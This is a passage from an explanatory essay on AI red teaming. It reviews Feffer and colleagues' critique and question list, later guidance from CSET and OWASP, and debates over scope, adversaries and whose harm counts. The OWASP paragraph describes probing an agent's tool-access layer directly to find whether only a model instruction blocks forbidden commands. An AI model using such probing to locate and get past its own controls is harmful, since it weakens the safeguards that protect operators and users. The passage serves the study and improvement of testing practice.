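Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and sorted them by type of risk. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks that people may reasonably disagree about, such as hate speech, and nineteen only with risks that Feffer and colleagues treat as undisputed, such as leaks of private information. Fourteen covered both kinds and two covered neither. The researchers worry that the disputable risks get too much attention, since some of the outputs would be acceptable in the right context.

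The line between the two kinds is less clear than they suggest. They place phishing material (deceptive emails that try to steal information or access) in the undisputed group and say it is never acceptable. But CISA's red team used deceptive emails to test a government organisation, and its work would have been less realistic without them. So even here, someone has to decide who may request phishing material and what they may request.

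Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to make exercises more concrete. Before a test, the organisers should say which version of the model they are testing, which weakness they are looking for and how much risk is acceptable. During the test, they should record who is on the team and whether its resources match a real adversary's. Afterwards, they should say who will see the report, who will repair the problems and how the repairs will be checked.

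These questions would expose flaws in the exercise itself. If a vendor tells the bank that it found nothing serious, the answers might show that two people tested the assistant in English for one afternoon. A merged team, a specialist AI team or a group of customers could all do equally shallow work. But the list can only expose a poor test, and the researchers describe it as a starting point that still needs evaluation.

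The name "red teaming" can mislead people. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) argues that borrowing established terms without the rigour behind them may create a false sense of safety. A customer who knows the term from security might assume that an AI company has tested how it detects and responds to attacks, when it has only tested its chatbot's answers.

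### What has changed since the 2024 study

The executive order whose definition Feffer and colleagues criticised is no longer in force. In Europe, what counts as an adequate test is now a legal question under the AI Act.

Public exercises have become more structured. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that the organisers of that year's DEF CON event tried to simulate a realistic model evaluation, after a first competition that focused on individual prompts. CSET found some progress towards agreement, but said questions remained about how to do red teaming and what it could achieve.

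OWASP's current guidance addresses several of the study's criticisms. OWASP advises testers to agree beforehand on which layers of a system they will test and how thoroughly, and to report as a finding any type of threat they didn't test. It also recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional security testing. For an agent, testers should bypass the model and send commands straight to the software that controls access to its tools. This will reveal whether an instruction to the model is the only thing stopping a forbidden command.

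Test results now also have more serious consequences, such as the restrictions on Mythos Preview and Fable 5. In those cases, at least, testing did more than reassure people. Theory has developed more slowly. Kennedy and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that AI red teaming still "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

### Where the positions really part

The camps are closer than they appear from their arguments. Feffer, Sinha and Heidari worked on both the 2024 study and the later case for merging the two practices. Blili-Hamelin worked on the public-interest report and also on a proposal for AI disclosure centres, which Sinha and colleagues cite as part of the opposing view. Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that testing a model with single prompts leaves out too much.

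They disagree more deeply about whose harm counts. Sinha and colleagues say a red team should put the goals of the organisation under test first, and they recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists if those goals concern harm to people's wellbeing. Putting the organisation's goals first works for a bank burglary, because the bank wants to prevent it as much as its customers do. But if bad loan advice leads to a late fee, the customer pays it and the bank collects it, so the bank has less reason to ask the red team to look for the problem.

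Merging the two practices need not leave that choice to the bank. In Europe's threat-led tests, a public authority already has a say in the scope of the attack. A regulator could require the red team's brief for testing an AI assistant to cover harm to customers, and customers could help write it. This would change current security practice, but within a structure that security testers already know.

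Researchers also disagree about whether red teaming needs an adversary. Sinha and colleagues consider imitating an adversary its defining feature. Singh and colleagues point out that people in AI use "adversarial" both for malicious attacks and for any test under unusual conditions. Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks come from the same design flaws, so one repair may prevent both. For example, a wandering deer or a deliberate decoy might distract a drone, and a better rule for leaving its route would help in either case.

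But some failures don't resemble any attack, so a team that starts by choosing an attacker may never find them. Khlaaf suggests making security threat modelling one part of a wider safety assessment, which could cover both attacks and these other failures. This seems better than making all AI red teaming a branch of security. The bank could have one team attack its whole service and have people who understand lending and debt test the loan advice. Both groups should share their findings, but only the first needs to take an attacker's point of view.

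The remaining dispute is about what companies do. Microsoft tells AI red teams to watch for existing security risks as well as new ones, and its own team already does much of what Sinha and colleagues want. But the red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* described organisational obstacles that made their work less effective. Research papers can't show how typical either experience is, because many company exercises never appear in them. Companies could help settle this by publishing their answers to Feffer and colleagues' questions, since most of the answers would be little use to an attacker.
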